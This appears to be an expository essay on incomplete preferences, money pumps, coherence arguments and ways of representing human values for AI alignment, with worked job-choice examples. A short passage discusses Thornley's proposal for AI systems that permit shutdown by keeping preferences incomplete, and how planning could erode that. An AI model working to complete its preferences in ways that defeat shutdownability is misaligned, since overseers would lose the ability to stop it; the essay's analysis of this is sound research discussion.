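Each function should give a gamble its expected utility. Any preorder with such a representation meets two conditions. The first is von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition together with its converse, which infers the ranking of the original gambles from the ranking of the mixed ones. The second is continuity: if every mixture of x and y that contains any x at all is better than z, then y is at least as good as z. McCarthy and colleagues prove that these conditions are also sufficient in simple enough cases, including all gambles over a finite list of prizes, but to their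 surprise, the conditions are not sufficient in general.

Suppose Ana has not yet settled her trade-offs and finds both Ben's and the ones she later adopts reasonable. With pay in thousands of dollars, the function she later adopts is pay + 2 × free hours + 3 × usefulness, and Ben's is pay + free hours + 2 × usefulness.

| Job | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 139 | 116 |
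| Clinic | 144 | 106 |
| School | 144 | 101 |
| Council | 124 | 91 |

Both functions put the other three jobs above the council. The clinic ranks above the school, because the first function ties them and the second puts the clinic higher. One function puts the bank above both the clinic and the school, and the other puts it below both, so the bank's pairs with the clinic and the school stay open. No single function can represent these preferences by treating open pairs as ties. It would have to give the bank the same number as both the clinic and the school, while giving the clinic a higher number than the school.

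Under the usual rule, Ana may choose any option that no other option beats, which leaves the bank and the clinic. The school is excluded because the clinic beats it, even though the bank does not. A second rule allows any option that at least one function ranks first, ties included, so it would also allow the school. The usual rule can also allow an option that the second rule excludes. Suppose a library job offers $75,000, 25 free hours and a usefulness of 5, which give it scores of 140 and 110. No other job beats it, but neither function ranks it first. If the scores also serve as utilities for gambles, an even chance of the bank or the clinic scores 141.5 and 111, which beats the library on both functions.

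The lack of a ranking between the bank and the clinic passes the small-improvement test. The bank would have to raise its offer by $5,000 to be preferred to the clinic, or cut it by $10,000 for the clinic to be preferred. Any smaller change leaves the two unranked.

Ana's next step depends on why there is a gap. If she thinks that one of the functions is correct and gives each a probability of one half, she can average them. The bank then gets 127.5, the clinic 125, the school 122.5 and the council 107.5, so every pair is ranked. Averaging works here because both functions are measured in dollars of pay, but utility functions in general have no common unit. If neither function is the correct one, she has nothing to assign probabilities to. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) mentions two further interpretations of the set: a person may be unsure about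 her future tastes, or the decision maker may be several people, each with a utility function.

When someone has no ranking between two prizes, it can be unclear whether she must prefer one gamble over them to another. Suppose one gamble gives Ana the bank job on heads and the clinic job on tails. A second gives her the clinic job on heads and the bank job on tails, with $1,000 added to the pay either way. Both functions score the second gamble one point higher. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson argue that she must prefer the second gamble, because it gives her the same chance of each job, at higher pay. The opposing principle permits her not to, because however the coin lands, she does not prefer the second gamble's prize to the first's. Anyone who represents preferences with a set of expected utility functions is committed to Francis and Gustafsson's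 view.

### A money pump against gaps

Mr. S. lost money because his preferences among three professorships were circular. Ana could lose money even though her preferences are not circular, through a scheme that Chang suggested in 1997. Ana holds the bank's offer of $90,000, and someone offers to exchange it for the clinic job. She does not prefer the bank job, so she may accept. He then offers her the bank job back at $89,000. She does not prefer the clinic job to that either, so she may accept again, which would leave her with her original job at $1,000 less.

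Ana's preferences don't require her to accept both swaps, so Gustafsson calls the pump non-forcing. It is also a poor scheme for the exploiter, who may end up only swapping one job for the other. To avoid any chance of loss, Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. Under this policy, once Ana has given up the bank job at $90,000, she keeps the clinic job rather than take the bank job back at $89,000.

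Thornley argues that the policy never makes a person act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she turned down A and must now choose between B and C, where B is worse than A. Under the policy, she takes C. If C were worse than B, it would also be worse than A. Then everything she could get by turning down A would be worse than A, and she would have foreseen this and kept A.

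Gustafsson objects that the bank job at $90,000 is no longer available when Ana makes her second choice, so giving it up is a sunk cost and only the options still open should matter to her. If so, taking the $89,000 job is not irrational, and her mistake must have been giving up the better offer earlier, when she could not rule out a loss. Gustafsson concludes that she should have been cautious, which means not taking a path that may leave her with something worse than she can have now and cannot leave her with anything better.

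An exploiter can use this caution to build a pump that does force Ana. She again starts with the bank job at $90,000 and knows that up to four offers are coming. The offers stop once she accepts one.

1. The bank job at $89,000.
2. The bank job at $88,000.
3. The clinic job at its normal $60,000.
4. The clinic job at $59,000.

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps her original job. She reasons backwards from the last offer. At the fourth, she has no preference between the clinic job at $59,000 and her original job, so she might accept. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with a worse-paid clinic job, and could not get her anything she prefers to the clinic job at $60,000. Being cautious, she would accept the third offer. This means that at the second offer she would be choosing between the bank job at $88,000 and the clinic job at $60,000, and might take either. Refusing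 the first offer could therefore leave her with the bank job at $88,000, and could not get her anything she prefers to the same job at $89,000. So she accepts the first offer and gives up $1,000 for nothing.

Thornley's policy blocks this pump too. If Ana refuses the bank job at $89,000, she will not accept it at $88,000, and if she refuses the clinic job at $60,000, she will not accept it at $59,000. She can therefore safely refuse the first offer. The two arguments differ over whether a lost option may influence a choice between those that remain. Gustafsson's pump works against people who ignore lost options, but not against those who follow Thornley's policy and take them into account. The objection that this policy honours sunk costs seems weak, because people usually object to honouring sunk costs on the grounds that it leads to worse choices. Ana uses her memory only to choose between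 options that her preferences leave open.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns this defence into a general rule. At each point the agent takes the plans acceptable by its present preferences and picks one that none of the others beat at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule avoids both forcing and non-forcing pumps, even when chance events affect what happens next. The agent's preferences need not be fully transitive, as long as no chain of "at least as good as" judgements that includes a strict preference leads back to its starting point. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality requires only this weaker condition, and Petersen's rule adapts one of Bradley's.

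### What coherence arguments establish

Thornley argues mainly against an argument common in work on AI safety. Its first premise is that certain "coherence theorems" show that any agent who cannot be represented as maximising expected utility may follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some available alternative in one respect and better in none. Its second premise is that advanced AI systems will avoid such strategies, and its conclusion is that they will maximise expected utility.

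Thornley finds that none of the theorems people cite supports the first step. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses but constrain only a person's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem shows that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some suitable set of probabilities, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Gustafsson's money pumps come closer, but they need further assumptions, such as the one about lost options. His pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness, so if the argument for completeness fails, they lose their support too.

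This criticism does not challenge the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem itself. Thornley argues that the threat of exploitation does not by itself give an agent a reason to accept completeness. Gustafsson makes a claim about what rationality requires, whereas Thornley asks how advanced artificial agents will behave. Even if Gustafsson is right that ideally rational agents ignore lost options, an AI system may remember them.

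### Committees with vetoes

So far Ana has been willing to swap one unranked option for another, but she could instead refuse every such swap and keep what she has. John Wentworth's post *Why Subagents?* models this behaviour as a committee whose members each have a utility function and veto any swap that would leave them worse off. The committee's preferences have a multi-utility representation, with one function for each member. It never returns to an option it has given up, because every swap it makes leaves at least one member better off and none worse off. Wentworth's main example was a financial market, which nobody can exploit although it may have no utility function of its own.

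Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that such a committee misses gains it could secure by completing its preferences. In their example, John and David share a pizza and can sometimes swap it for another.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
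| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both like pepperoni more than mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. John therefore vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Before the offers start, they sign a contract in which both give up these vetoes. In the first swap, John loses 1 and David gains 2. In the second, John gains 2 and David loses 1. If the swaps happen equally often, each man gains 1 for every pair of swaps, and the net effect is that pepperoni replaces mushroom on some pizzas. If the second swap would happen twice as often as the first, they can toss a coin at the start to decide whether David gives up his veto. When both vetoes are given up, the committee ranks all five toppings: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

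Wentworth and Lorell extend the argument to any system that prefers B to A and has no preference between C and either of them. Such a system can always add preferences at random so that C is as likely as before and B replaces A some of the time. They conclude that it has an incentive to keep doing so until it maximises a single utility function. They present this as a sketch and list several gaps. The members think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If the members disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no contract that both want.

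The argument is most persuasive for real groups whose members can make binding agreements. For one person with gaps in her preferences, it shows that refusing every swap between unranked options is wasteful, but she can avoid the waste by planning ahead. If she knows she can exchange mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, she can plan to make both swaps because she prefers pepperoni to mushroom. She does not need to rank anchovy against either one. For this reason, Petersen denies that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies.

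A planner of this kind may also gradually come to act as if her preferences were complete. This matters for Thornley's proposal to design AI systems that let people shut them down, because the proposal relies on a system's preferences staying incomplete. Petersen finds limits to this effect for an agent that does not know which choices lie ahead. The agent completes none of its preferences if no new options appear, and if new ones do appear, the number of mutually incomparable options permanently limits how far the process can go.

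A reader commenting on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that under Petersen's rule the agent still completes its preferences, but does it all at the start, when it picks its plan. Petersen answers this type of worry by saying that picking a plan is different from acquiring a preference. A hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water may pick the hay arbitrarily. Once it sets off, an observer can predict where it will end up, but the water was just as acceptable when it chose. To find out whether the mule had come to prefer hay, the observer would have to return it to the start several times, with a little more water in the bucket, and see whether it still sometimes went for the water.

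## Recording reasons as well as rankings

Even a ranking that covers every pair of jobs omits Ana's reasons for it. She may prefer the clinic to the bank because she values helping people, because she likes quiet neighbourhoods, out of habit after ten years in clinics, or because her mother insists. In all four cases the ranking contains the same entry, clinic ≻ bank. So if the clinic moves to a noisy street, her mother relents, or a hospital makes her an offer, an adviser who has only the ranking cannot tell which of her preferences still hold.

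Several researchers conclude that a formal account of value should include reasons, and some have built structures that do. Including reasons takes more effort, makes the structures larger and sometimes reduces accuracy.

### Why preference is a thin concept

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue against treating preferences as the basic unit for describing what people value. A preference ranks one option above another, but doesn't show whether the person tends to choose that option, likes it more, or has judged it better after reflection. Philosophers call such a concept thin because it conveys only that something is better. Thick concepts, such as beauty, humour and health, also describe the thing they evaluate. On this view, people construct their preferences from reasons that involve thick concepts, so one has to know a person's reasons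 to predict how she would rank unfamiliar options in a way she would endorse.

A natural approach is to score each value separately and combine the scores in a utility function, as Ana does with pay + 2 × free hours + 3 × usefulness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much in favour of this approach but find it incomplete. Ana's function ranks every pair of options, even where she cannot weigh one value against another. It includes her rate of $3,000 for a point of usefulness, but not her justification for that rate. It also takes the usefulness scores as given, although judging them may be the hard part. For example, deciding whether an action is helpful requires working out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action brings that person closer to it.

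Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to model decisions in three stages: evaluate, commensurate and decide. Ana first judges the jobs by each value separately. The bank comes first on pay, the school on free time, and the clinic and the school tie on usefulness. She then weighs these judgements against each other where she can, and may record why. She might trade $3,000 in pay for a point of usefulness because any of the salaries would cover her rent. Where she has no basis for a trade-off, she leaves the pair unranked. Finally, she uses the resulting order to choose. If rents double, an adviser with this record knows to revisit the trade-off but not the usefulness scores. The model describes how people decide and is not a design for AI systems. The researchers accept that people often skip the stages and act from habit.

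### Preferences, text and structured values

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) contrast preferences with two other ways of recording what people care about. One is unstructured text, such as a company's mission statement or the principles that developers write for a language model. The other, which they favour, is a "thick model of value". It specifies what form a value must take and how values relate to each other, but leaves open which values anyone should hold. They compare it to a grammar, which restricts what counts as a sentence without determining what people talk about.

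Their main example is a question to a chatbot from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The same participant in a survey might contribute any of the following:

| Form | What the survey records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Advise her to keep the baby ≻ advise an abortion | No reason given |
| Unstructured text | "Follow Biblical teachings" | Many possible readings |
| Structured value | Look for trusted mentors with more life experience whom she could consult | Few working systems so far |

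Their first complaint is that preferences mix values with everything else that affects choice. Someone who puts her career before her relationships has the same ranking whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. Economists have tried to filter out such influences, for instance by ignoring choices made under addiction or by asking what a person would prefer with full information. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone still has to decide which conditions disqualify a choice and how much information is enough, and the ranking does not settle either question. Even choosing what to ask requires some theory of value. An interviewer who wants to find out whether a person values integrity might ask about keeping a promise under pressure, but only if he already has an idea of what integrity involves.

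Without reasons, rankings also make disagreements look like differences of taste. Suppose one group ranks free speech above content moderation because open debate helps people find the truth, and another ranks them the other way round because harmful speech threatens people's dignity and safety. If both groups record their reasons, they can discuss whether a particular rule would obstruct debate or protect anyone.

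Text can include reasons, but it does not determine how to apply them. Edelman and colleagues imagine a student who asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. A chatbot told to be helpful might supply the answers so that the student passes, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without answering. If its developers add "but be safe" after an accident, it might start refusing all medical questions. Text can also consist of slogans, such as "Abolish the Police", which may summarise a considered view about community safety or merely signal loyalty to a political side.

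They make an exception for law, which is written in words but comes with precedents, roles and procedures for interpretation. The difference between text and thick models is therefore one of degree. A long document with worked cases and stated priorities would avoid some of the problems they describe.

They suggest four ways to make a model thicker:

- Restrict what values can be about. Acquiring wealth, an instrumental value, would not qualify.
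- Require a connection to real life, such as a community that actually follows the norm.
- Test whether the value holds up widely. Honesty tends to be useful to different people in different times and places.
- Require each new value to improve on an old one. Respect for the person one is talking to may improve on both honesty and tact, because it explains when each should take priority.

### Values as criteria of choice

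Collecting people's values requires a definition of a value. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) found that work on AI alignment offered few concrete definitions of human values. They take theirs from the philosopher Charles Taylor, for whom values are criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. For example, a woman picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Her wish for intimacy expresses a value, but she cares about the opening hours only because she needs the restaurant to be open.

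To make this precise, they ask what a person pays attention to. An attentional policy is a criterion she attends to when making a choice. It is constitutive if she considers attending to it part of living well. A value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in a particular kind of choice. Each value goes on a card with a title, a short summary and a list of the policies. One word may cover several values. For example, three people may all value honesty, but one may attend to the limits of her evidence, another to how listeners might misunderstand her, and the third to whether her words feel true to herself.

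Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 people who matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions to a chatbot: the one about abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do homework, or one about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The language model GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its answer. When participants replied with a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to. Of the participants, 97% arrived at a card, and the researchers had 85 values after merging duplicates.

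One woman began by writing that an abortion would be murder. During the interview she recalled once thinking she was pregnant, how scared she had been, and how she had since learned to look to the Bible for guidance. GPT-4 summarised this as a card called "Religious Adherence", which would have the chatbot help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that this should apply only to Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. GPT-4 replied that the card would not guide conversations with all users, and she accepted it, "but only with fellow Christians". The card does not include that condition, so it expresses a more tolerant value than the one she stated.

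### A graph of wiser values

A collection of cards does not determine which value should guide a particular answer, so Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants which values are wiser than others in a given context, such as advising someone in distress. By their definition, a person considers value A wiser than value B if she no longer needs B once she has learned to choose by A. She may no longer need B because A captures what really mattered about it or balances it against other concerns.

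GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another. In one, a person who has always relied on discipline feels exhausted, talks to a friend about astronomy and comes to see curiosity as the better route to achievement. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the character had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers linked the two values. They call the result a moral graph. It had 100 links and only one small cycle, whose links they ignored. Some pairs have no link, such as curiosity and a healthy family environment. Participants judged neither wiser than the other because the two concern different goods.

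The researchers used PageRank, a method for ranking web pages, to find the leading values in each context. A value gains more by beating a high-ranking value than by beating a low-ranking one. In a simplified version, a value's score is 1 plus 0.85 times the scores of the values it beats, and each value loses at most once. Suppose X beats two values that have no wins, A beats three such values, and D beats only A. Then X scores 2.7, A scores 3.55, and D ranks first with 4.02.

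Klingefjord and colleagues hoped this would bring out expertise without anyone having to name the experts. They looked at women who had had or considered an abortion. The value these women expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top of the PageRank order as more judgements came in, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This result is encouraging but covers only one value in one scenario.

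Of the participants surveyed, 89.1% felt well represented by the process. The researchers also showed people their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% thought their value's position was fair. When participants chose which values would be wise in their scenario, they picked values from other scenarios about as often as values from their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the time). The researchers take this as evidence that the values generalise. However, their software chose which values to offer partly by their similarity to the participant's own, which probably made agreement more likely.

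These figures concern people's opinions of the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on it, so they could not say whether it leads to better answers. They also acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants, and GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like progress. Showing some participants a story that runs from curiosity to discipline would help measure the effect. There is good reason to expect one, since *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form their preferences while answering questions about them. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate.

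### Taxonomies that end in checkable conditions

A value card still consists of phrases that a person or a language model has to interpret. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2023) represents values formally so that computers can check whether behaviour fits them. Its value taxonomy is a graph V = (N, E, I), where N is a set of nodes, E is a set of arrows from general nodes to more specific ones, and I assigns each node an importance, which may be undefined. Some nodes are labels, such as "fairness", and others are properties, which are conditions that a program can test. Properties are always at the bottom of the graph. A node may have several parents, as "equal treatment" belongs under both equality and social justice, but the arrows never form a loop.

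Importance has to be coherent, meaning a parent value's importance is an average of its children's. If two kinds of fairness have importance 0.8 and 0.6, a simple average gives fairness an importance of 0.7. In Osman and d'Inverno's examples, the scale runs from −1, for a value someone opposes, to 1.

They illustrate the taxonomy with uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks. A community of single mothers took fairness to mean that nobody should ask for more help than she offers. This didn't suit a community supporting older people, who usually needed help and had none to offer. That community took fairness to mean dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. The taxonomy can include both conditions under fairness, and each community can assign an importance of 0 to any condition it considers irrelevant.

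To score a community's behaviour, Osman and d'Inverno multiply each property's importance by how well the behaviour satisfies it, add the results and divide by the number of properties. Suppose balanced give and take has importance 1 and satisfaction 0.5, while an even division of work has importance 0.5 and satisfaction 0.9. The score is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475. Fully satisfying both properties would score only 0.75, so the score is not a percentage of perfect fairness.

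Communities can discuss what fairness means to them, but Osman and d'Inverno leave it to engineers to write the properties. Mistakes at this step are easy to make. They describe their first property as requiring a member's requests for help to be in proportion to her offers, to discourage people who only take. But their formula is satisfied when requests divided by offers is greater than 1, so it rewards members who ask for more than they offer. A program that used this formula would label as "fairness" the opposite of what the single mothers meant.

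### Separating what a value means from how much it counts

Two people may disagree because they understand a value differently or because they give it different weight. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) separate the two in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*. They define a grounding as a set of rankings of the options, one for each value, such as train journeys ranked from least to most comfortable. A person's value system is an overall ranking built on that grounding. They represent this ranking with a score for each option on each value and positive weights that add up to 1. They assume that everyone in a society shares the same grounding but that groups may weight the values differently.

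The meanings and the weights have to be learned together. Suppose three options rank a, c, b from best to worst on one value and b, c, a on another, and a person's overall ranking is a, b, c. Let a score 1 on the first value and 0 on the second, and let b score 0 and 1. If c scores 0.3 on both, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 produce the person's overall ranking, with totals of 0.6 for a, 0.4 for b and 0.3 for c. If c instead scores 0.3 on the first value and 0.7 on the second, the ranking on each value is unchanged, but no weights produce the person's overall ranking. The first value must have the larger weight for a to score higher than b, and c then scores higher than b too.

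Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their method on data from 388 people in Switzerland, who had each chosen between two train routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that three values guided the choices: saving time, saving money and comfort. They defined a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. If it was better in only one respect, the learning system could rank either route as more comfortable.

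With a single value system for everyone, the method reproduced 80.7% of a person's choices on average and put almost all the weight on comfort. The method was free to define comfort in 28% of cases, and the researchers suspect that part of what it labelled comfort was simply whatever best predicted people's choices.

With three value systems, the figure rose to 84.5%. About 262 people fell into a group that cared mainly about comfort, 88 into one that cared mainly about time, and 38 into one that cared mainly about cost. The groups fit information that the system did not use. In the time group, 23% were travelling on business, compared with 9% overall, and in the cost group, 16% were going shopping, compared with 8% overall. The number of groups was partly a judgement call. The researchers' own measure, which rewards groups that differ from each other and represent their members well, favoured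 two, but they chose three because two were hardly more accurate than one.

They also trained an ordinary reward model on the same choices, without any values. It reproduced about 96.4% of them, although it treated the whole society as a single person. A single value system that was allowed to depart from the researchers' definitions reproduced 89.5%, but its measure of saving time then agreed with theirs in only 64% of comparisons. A plain utility function was clearly better at predicting choices like these. The structured model is easier to inspect, and it can show that a traveller in a hurry and one on a budget differ in their priorities. The experiment did not test whether the structured model predicts better when circumstances change, which is the main advantage critics of preferences claim for recording reasons.

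### Deciding what counts as a value

The researchers in this experiment, not the travellers, defined comfort. Someone has to make such decisions in every structured account, and the results can differ widely. *Value Imprint* (2024) describes a hierarchy of human values for auditing the data used to train language models. The hierarchy is based on the researchers' own knowledge of the field and concentrates on Western values, although they designed it so that others could extend it. *Values in the Wild* (2025) instead collects values from real conversations with the language model Claude. It reports 3,307 distinct values in what the model wrote and 2,483 in what people explicitly said. Its list includes "strategic thinking", which Taylor's definition would exclude for anyone who wants it only as a means to other goals.

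The influence of Ana's mother is harder to classify. If Ana takes the clinic job only to avoid an argument, most people would call that pressure. If she believes a daughter should honour her parents' wishes, the same decision expresses a value. Edelman and colleagues say their approach leaves the choice of values to individuals and communities, but any rule for separating values from pressure has to take a position on cases like this.

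Tastes and habits also affect how well a decision suits someone. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values, and point out that all four affect what people do. An adviser who recorded Ana's values but not her taste for quiet neighbourhoods might recommend a job she would dislike. Labelling each reason by type is safer than discarding everything that is not a value.

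### Putting reasons into the options

A defender of utility functions can reply that reasons need no new kind of structure, because we can include them in the description of each option. "Ana takes the clinic job to help patients" and "Ana takes the clinic job because her mother insists" are different options, and she can rank the first above the second. Kanwal and Tran mention economic models that keep a single preference relation but apply it to richer things, such as menus. Suppose a dieter prefers a restaurant that serves only salad to one that serves salad and cake. A ranking of dishes could not explain this, since the second restaurant offers everything the first does. A ranking of menus can reflect her wish to avoid temptation.

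The reply is correct in principle, as Edelman and colleagues concede when they say that preferences cannot encode justifications "without impractically large state spaces". If each of ten possible reasons may or may not apply to Ana's decision, each job has 1,024 versions. Her four jobs become 4,096 options, and the six pairs she had to compare become 8,386,560. Nobody could offer her most of these choices, so the extra rankings would have to come from what she says about herself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar point about all ways of representing preferences: a complete list of comparisons can express almost anything, but takes up a vast amount of space and gives little guidance in new situations. Utility functions are useful in practice because people usually build them to be compact. If each reason added or subtracted a fixed amount regardless of the job and the other reasons,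 Ana would need only 14 numbers, one for each job and one for each reason.

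## Testing whether value splits into independent parts

Describing Ana's preferences with only 14 numbers assumes that her reasons never interact. Her formula for the jobs themselves, pay + 2 × free hours + 3 × usefulness, relies on a similar assumption about attributes, the features that differ between options and matter to her. The assumption fails for Ben, who values a free hour more when he has money to travel. Decision analysts have worked out which conditions a person's preferences must meet for a sum to represent them, and which questions to ask to check those conditions.

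### Sums for sure outcomes

The basic condition is preferential independence. A group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest if a person's ranking of that group stays the same whatever the fixed levels of the others. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004), in *CP-nets*, define it formally. Let x₁ and x₂ be any two ways of filling in the group, and y₁ and y₂ any two ways of filling in everything else. Then

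x₁y₁ ≽ x₂y₁ if and only if x₁y₂ ≽ x₂y₂.

To test this, an interviewer fixes the other attributes at one level, asks the person to choose, then changes that level and asks again. Suppose Ben can have either $10,000 more pay or five more points of usefulness. His score was his spare money in thousands multiplied by his free hours, plus 40 for each point of usefulness, so the five points always add 200. With 10 free hours a week, the money adds 100, so he prefers the usefulness. With 30, the money adds 300, so he prefers the money. Pay and usefulness, taken as a pair, are therefore not preferentially independent of free time.

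Each attribute passes the test on its own, because Ben always wants more pay, more free time and more usefulness. An interviewer who tested them one at a time would miss the problem. Single attributes also reveal little about trade-offs. As Boutilier and colleagues point out, if someone always prefers a₁ to a₂ and b₁ to b₂, then a₁b₁ is her best outcome and a₂b₂ her worst, but nothing follows about a₁b₂ and a₂b₁. (Some people's rankings of a single attribute even reverse with circumstances, and no sum can represent those.)

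With three or more attributes, preferential independence is enough for a sum. Debreu proved this in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, which first appeared in 1960. Suppose a person's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, at least three attributes matter to her, and every group of attributes is preferentially independent of the others. Then there are separate scores v₁, v₂, …, vₙ such that

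v(x) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

ranks all sure options as she does. Any other set of scores that works differs only in its zero points and in a unit common to all the attributes. The interviewer does not have to test every group, because n − 1 overlapping pairs are enough.

The proof builds the scores by starting from some job and finding a rise in pay, a rise in free time and a rise in usefulness that Ana likes equally. Each rise scores 1. Since she is indifferent between the rise in pay and the rise in free time, independence implies that she stays indifferent when the job also comes with the rise in usefulness. The same reasoning applies to the other pairs, so any two rises together are as good as any other two, and each combination can score 2. Further steps extend the scale in the same way.

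The argument doesn't work with only two attributes, because there is no third one to hold fixed. A further requirement, the Thomsen condition, is then needed. Suppose Ana is indifferent between $50,000 with 30 free hours and $60,000 with 25, and also between $60,000 with 40 free hours and $80,000 with 30. Under the condition, she must also be indifferent between $50,000 with 40 hours and $80,000 with 25. If her preferences are a sum of scores for salary and free time, each of the first two indifferences gives an equation, and the third follows from adding these equations and cancelling the scores for $60,000 and for 30 hours. If she prefers one of the last two jobs to the other, no scores for salary and free time can be added to represent her preferences.

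Both results need attributes with finely graded levels. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* calls an attribute solvable, roughly, if some level of it can exactly offset a change in another attribute. Pay usually qualifies, but a company car may not, because one either gets it or doesn't. Independence alone guarantees a sum only if at least three attributes are solvable, or at least two if the Thomsen condition also holds. There are counterexamples in both cases when fewer attributes are solvable.

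### Sums for gambles

A sum that ranks sure options correctly may still misrank gambles. Suppose Ben cares only about spare money multiplied by free hours. We could then rank his jobs by adding the logarithms of the two amounts, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Suppose he must choose between a job whose product is certain to be 400 and an even chance of jobs whose products are 100 and 900. If the product is also his utility for gambles, he prefers the gamble, which averages 500. But the sum of logarithms (to base 10) averages 2.48 for the gamble and is 2.60 for the sure job, so using it would wrongly rank the sure job first.

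Two stronger conditions therefore concern gambles. An attribute is utility independent of the others if a person's preferences among gambles on it stay the same whatever the fixed levels of the others. Two attributes are additively independent if her preferences among gambles depend only on the chances of each level of each attribute, and not on which levels occur together. An interviewer could test the three conditions by putting these questions to Ana:

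| Condition | Question | Answer that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Preferential independence | Would you rather have $10,000 more pay or five more points of usefulness? | The same choice at every level of free time |
| Utility independence | What certain salary is as good as an even chance of $50,000 or $90,000? | The same salary at every level of free time and usefulness |
| Additive independence | Would you rather toss a coin between high pay with ample free time and low pay with little, or between high pay with little free time and low pay with ample? | Indifference |

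An analyst can reject an independence condition after one answer but needs to ask many similar questions to confirm it. Additive independence implies utility independence, which implies preferential independence for the same attributes. Neither converse holds in general. A utility function for gambles is a sum of one function per attribute exactly when the attributes are additively independent.

Utility independence allows a slightly more complicated form. Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, derives it for two attributes x and y. Let x₀ and y₀ be their starting levels, and set u(x₀, y₀) = 0. If x is utility independent of y, the utility functions for x at different levels of y rank gambles identically, so they differ only in zero point and unit:

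u(x, y) = f(y)·u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y).

If y is also utility independent of x, then in the same way

u(x, y) = g(x)·u(x₀, y) + u(x, y₀).

Equating the two and rearranging gives

[f(y) − 1] / u(x₀, y) = [g(x) − 1] / u(x, y₀).

The left side depends only on y and the right side only on x. They can be equal everywhere only if both are some constant c, so

u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y) + c·u(x, y₀)·u(x₀, y).

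The interviewer now needs only a utility function for each attribute, a common scale for the two, and c. If c is 0, the overall utility function is the sum of the two scaled functions.

### When attributes reinforce each other

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's multiplicative form extends this to any number of attributes:

1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂)…(1 + Kkₙuₙ).

Here uᵢ is the utility of attribute i by itself, from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best. The constant kᵢ is the overall utility of having attribute i at its best and everything else at its worst. K measures how the attributes interact. Putting every attribute at its best gives 1 + K = (1 + Kk₁)…(1 + Kkₙ), which determines K. If the kᵢ add up to 1, K is 0 and the sum u = k₁u₁ + … + kₙuₙ replaces the product.

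For three or more attributes, the interviewer can pick one and check whether it is utility independent of the others and whether each pair containing it is preferentially independent of the rest. If all these conditions hold, the utility function is either additive or multiplicative. There are as many conditions as attributes, and Keeney's *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974) argues that people can reasonably check them because each involves only trade-offs between two attributes or gambles on one.

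Suppose Carla wants free time and company, mostly so she can have them together. Each has k = 0.4, so 1 + K = (1 + 0.4K)² and K = 1.25. With either one alone, 1 + 1.25u = 1.5, so u = 0.4. With both, 1 + 1.25u = 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so u = 1.

An adviser who assumes that the values of free time and company add gives each a weight of 0.5. These weights rank the sure outcomes correctly, with both best, either alone next, and neither worst. But suppose Carla can choose between free time for certain and a gamble with a 45% chance of both and a 55% chance of neither. The adviser values the sure option at 0.5 and the gamble at 0.45, so he recommends the sure option. Carla prefers the gamble, because it is worth 0.45 to her and free time alone is worth only 0.4. He would make the same mistake whenever the chance of getting both is between 40% and 50%.

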